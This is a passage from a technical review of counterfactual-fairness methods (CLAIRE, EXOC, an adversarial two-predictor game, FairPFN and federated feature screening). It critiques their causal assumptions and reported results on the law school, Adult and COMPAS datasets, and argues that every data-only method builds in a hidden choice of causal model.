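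The Adult results are weaker evidence. The team learned a diagram from the data, removed the arrows that pointed into sex, and drew one graph at random from the result to serve as the truth. This test cannot reveal errors in the diagram. Removing an arrow into sex, rather than reversing it, may also delete a real effect of sex. The predictors seem to have used a different diagram from the one that produced the true graph, because otherwise the third row should again show no unfairness. CF-ICG's accuracy of 75.3% is slightly below the figure of about 76% that a constant prediction achieves on the full dataset.

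Su and colleagues tested robustness by removing or reversing between 20% and 60% of the arrows in a simulated graph. Every method got worse, but CF-ICG declined least, partly because it relies on the arrows next to A. With 20 variables and 40 arrows, a variable has four arrows on average, so about nine in ten random errors would affect arrows that don't touch A. Real errors might not be spread so evenly.

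### CLAIRE: generated samples without a graph

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, dispense with the graph. (The GAN described earlier is the work of a different Ma.) Their method, CLAIRE, trains an autoencoder whose codes must be independent of A, which it enforces with either an MMD penalty or an adversary. For each person, it draws 20 codes, decodes them under every value of A and averages the results. It then trains a predictor g on a representation Φ of the features, minimising

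average over groups of [ R(g∘Φ) + λ( dR(w·g∘Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ] + β × distance( Φ(x), Φ(x̌) ).

R is the prediction error within a group. The squared term is zero when no group could reduce its error by scaling its predictions up or down. It is meant to discourage features whose relationship with the outcome varies between groups. The last term makes the representation of a real record similar to that of its counterfactual sample.

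Two causal assumptions remain: A has no causes, and the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group. The second fails in the worked law school example, where A lowers later results by 0.2 among students with the same scores. It also fails in the interview example.

Another difficulty is that CLAIRE's encoder does not take A as input. Two students with grades of 3.0 whose records differ only in A get the same code, although the grade error is 0.2 for the student with A = 1 and −0.2 for the student with A = 0. The encoder can make the code independent of A only by discarding much of the information that distinguishes students.

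Ma, Guo and colleagues used race as A and compared CLAIRE with two methods that received a causal graph. They treated that graph as correct and used it to generate the test counterfactuals. The distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of predictions must move to match another.

| Method | Law school error | Law school distance | Adult accuracy | Adult distance |
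|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.896 | 65.66 | 81.5% | 5.22 |
| Without race | 0.909 | 10.09 | 80.9% | 1.98 |
| Background variables, graph given | 0.932 | 0.019 | 74.5% | 0.025 |
| Fairness penalty, graph given | 0.929 | 0.020 | 74.8% | 0.029 |
| CLAIRE with adversary | 0.910 | 0.018 | 78.0% | 0.023 |
| Constant | 0.952 | 0 | 74.5% | 0 |

CLAIRE was about as fair as the methods given the graph, and more accurate. But those methods used linear or logistic regression, so some of the accuracy difference may come from the type of predictor.

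The law school result is also hard to explain if the predictor does not take race as an input, as the notation Φ(x) implies. CLAIRE had almost the same error as the regression without race. If two functions of the same two scores both come close to the lowest possible error, they must give most students similar predictions, yet the measured distances are 0.018 and 10.09. One formula in the paper includes race as an input to Φ, which might explain the gap.

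A simulation with four groups tested the effect of wrong graphs. For the method based on background variables, the distance between predictions for the largest group and a small one rose from 2.55 with the true graph to 3.62 when the graph omitted the arrow from A to a feature. CLAIRE with the adversary had a distance of 2.49, slightly better than the other method with the true graph. However, that method had to estimate the background variables, and its distance would have been zero with their true values. The result is evidence that CLAIRE estimated well in a simulation that largely fits its assumptions, but it does not show that the graph is unnecessary.

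### Adding a hidden cause of A

In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the opposite assumption about A. Their method, EXOC, assumes that a hidden variable S′ causes both A and the outcome Y, so it replaces the arrow from A to Y with A ← S′ → Y. It infers S′ and a second hidden variable, the knowledge K from the Level 2 law school model, then predicts Y from both. Training requires no counterfactual samples. An extra penalty that pulls S′ towards another hidden variable lets the user trade accuracy for fairness.

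Tian and colleagues argue that EXOC has a tighter bound on unfairness than a predictor based on K alone, because changing A no longer changes Y. But this follows from deleting the arrow. The bound also applies to the outcome rather than the prediction, and the deleted arrow would not affect a predictor that uses only K.

On the law school data, EXOC had an error of 0.902 and a Wasserstein distance of 3.88, compared with 0.904 and 3.98 for the predictor based on K. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations between runs. The advantage was clearer on the Adult data, where accuracy was 74.8% for EXOC and 72.7% for the predictor based on K. That predictor used an assumed graph rather than one known to be true.

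The test counterfactuals came from an autoencoder that, like CLAIRE's, makes its codes independent of A. If S′ caused both A and the outcome, a code that captured S′ would be associated with A. The test therefore uses a causal model that conflicts with EXOC's.

CLAIRE did slightly worse than the predictor based on K in these tests, with a distance of 4.10 against 3.98. In CLAIRE's own paper, the two were about equal. The distances are not comparable between the two papers, because the predictor based on K scored 0.019 in CLAIRE's paper on the same 20,412 students.

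### A game between two predictors

Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, replace counterfactual samples with a contest. An encoder turns the features into a representation Z. One predictor estimates the outcome from Z, and the other uses both Z and A. The encoder tries to make the first predictor accurate and to leave the second with no advantage. The goal is

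H( Y | Z, do(A) ) = H( Y | Z ),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty and do(A) denotes an intervention on A. In words, once Z is known, A provides no further information about the outcome.

This condition gives the right answer in the original red car example, where A improves the prediction of accidents from X, so the encoder has to discard X. But it fails if accidents depend only on the preference for red cars, so that Y = X = 2A + U. If Z is X, A adds nothing to the prediction and the condition holds, yet changing A changes the prediction by 2. The same problem arises whenever A affects the outcome only through recorded features, as race might affect arrests through neighbourhood.

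Duong and colleagues compared their method with predictors based on two guessed graphs for each dataset, and none of the comparisons used a true graph. On the law school data, their method had a lower error (0.900, compared with 0.906 to 0.914) and a smaller Wasserstein distance. On the COMPAS data, it had a higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people who did and did not reoffend (66.8%, compared with 50.0% to 62.3%).

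The fairness scores for COMPAS and Adult do not use A either. They measure how unevenly prediction errors are spread across people, so a predictor that reproduced biased records exactly would get a perfect score.

### FairPFN: a prior made of simulated worlds

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, for use on many datasets. They simulated about 1.5 million causal models in which a binary protected attribute A has no causes and affects some features and the outcome. They then ran each model again with the arrows out of A removed to get a fair outcome for every simulated person. They trained the transformer to predict these fair outcomes from the original, biased records.

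For a new dataset, the user only has to identify A. The transformer reads the records and makes its predictions without further training. In theory, it approximates

p( y_fair | x, D ) ∝ ∫ p( y_fair | x, φ ) p( D | φ ) p( φ ) dφ,

where D is the dataset and φ a causal model. Each causal model contributes according to how well it explains the data and how common it was in the simulations. Simulated fair outcomes take the place of counterfactual samples, much as in the fair world of Bothmann and colleagues.

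Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets against other methods, two of which were given the true causal quantities. In 40% of the datasets, no other method matched or beat it on both fairness and accuracy while doing better on at least one. They also measured how closely each method reproduced the average of the predictions for the real record and its true counterfactual, an approach like that of Zhou and colleagues. The differences from this average had a standard deviation of 0.06 for both FairPFN and a predictor given the true background variables. Flipping A, leaving the features unchanged and averaging the two predictions gave 0.07, so by this measure FairPFN is only slightly better than this crude shortcut.

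On the law school and Adult data, changing race altered FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.01 on average. The largest individual change was below 0.05 on the law school data. For Adult, the paper gives it as below 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another. Robertson and colleagues also tried CLAIRE on the Adult data and found it little better than a standard method for group fairness.

FairPFN assumes that there is only one protected attribute, A, and that nothing causes A. If either assumption is false, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and its predictions may discriminate even though they look normal. It also separates the effects of A from noise poorly when there are few records, and its largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 people.

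### Where the causal choice is made

The coin example gives a simple test of whether a method can do without causal knowledge. In Model 1, X = U. In Model 2, changing A reverses X. Let f(x, a) be a prediction based on X and A. Fairness under Model 1 requires

f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1),

while fairness under Model 2 requires

f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1).

Together, these make all four predictions equal, so only a constant predictor is fair under both models. Because both models produce the same data, a method that takes only the data as input cannot distinguish them, and any non-constant predictor it returns is unfair under at least one of them. Ma, Guo and colleagues concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without a causal model.

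Each method builds in a choice of causal model. CLAIRE withholds A from the encoder, so the encoder cannot represent Model 2's U, which can be recovered from X only if A is known. The game of Duong and colleagues uses an independence condition. If the outcome depends only on X, then X satisfies the condition and counts as fair, which is correct only under Model 1. In EXOC, the choice is part of the hand-specified graph.

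For FairPFN, Bayes' theorem identifies the source. Since both models give the data the same probability,

P(Model 1 | D) / P(Model 2 | D) = P(Model 1) / P(Model 2).

The ratio on the right depends only on the simulations, so more data does not change it. The simulated networks can produce a reversal like Model 2's only with a particular combination of weights, while Model 1 needs only a missing connection between A and X. FairPFN therefore probably favours Model 1, which is the wrong choice in the interview example. Before relying on such a method, a modeller could simulate the kind of discrimination that seems plausible and check whether the method removes it.

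In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) study organisations that hold different columns of data about the same people, such as a bank and an employer. Their method screens each feature by testing whether adding a privacy-protected summary of A to the organisation's other features improves the prediction of that feature. They call this screening "graph-free", but explicitly state that its goal is not causal identification.

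On its own, that test would misclassify features in both three-variable examples. In A → G → L, A does not help predict test scores once grades are known, so test scores look like a non-descendant of A. In A → X ← U, A helps predict aggressiveness once the preference for red cars is known, so aggressiveness looks like a descendant of A. Wasif and colleagues use the test results only to suggest candidates for review. A declared policy then specifies which features stay fixed, which may change with A, and which count as forbidden proxies.
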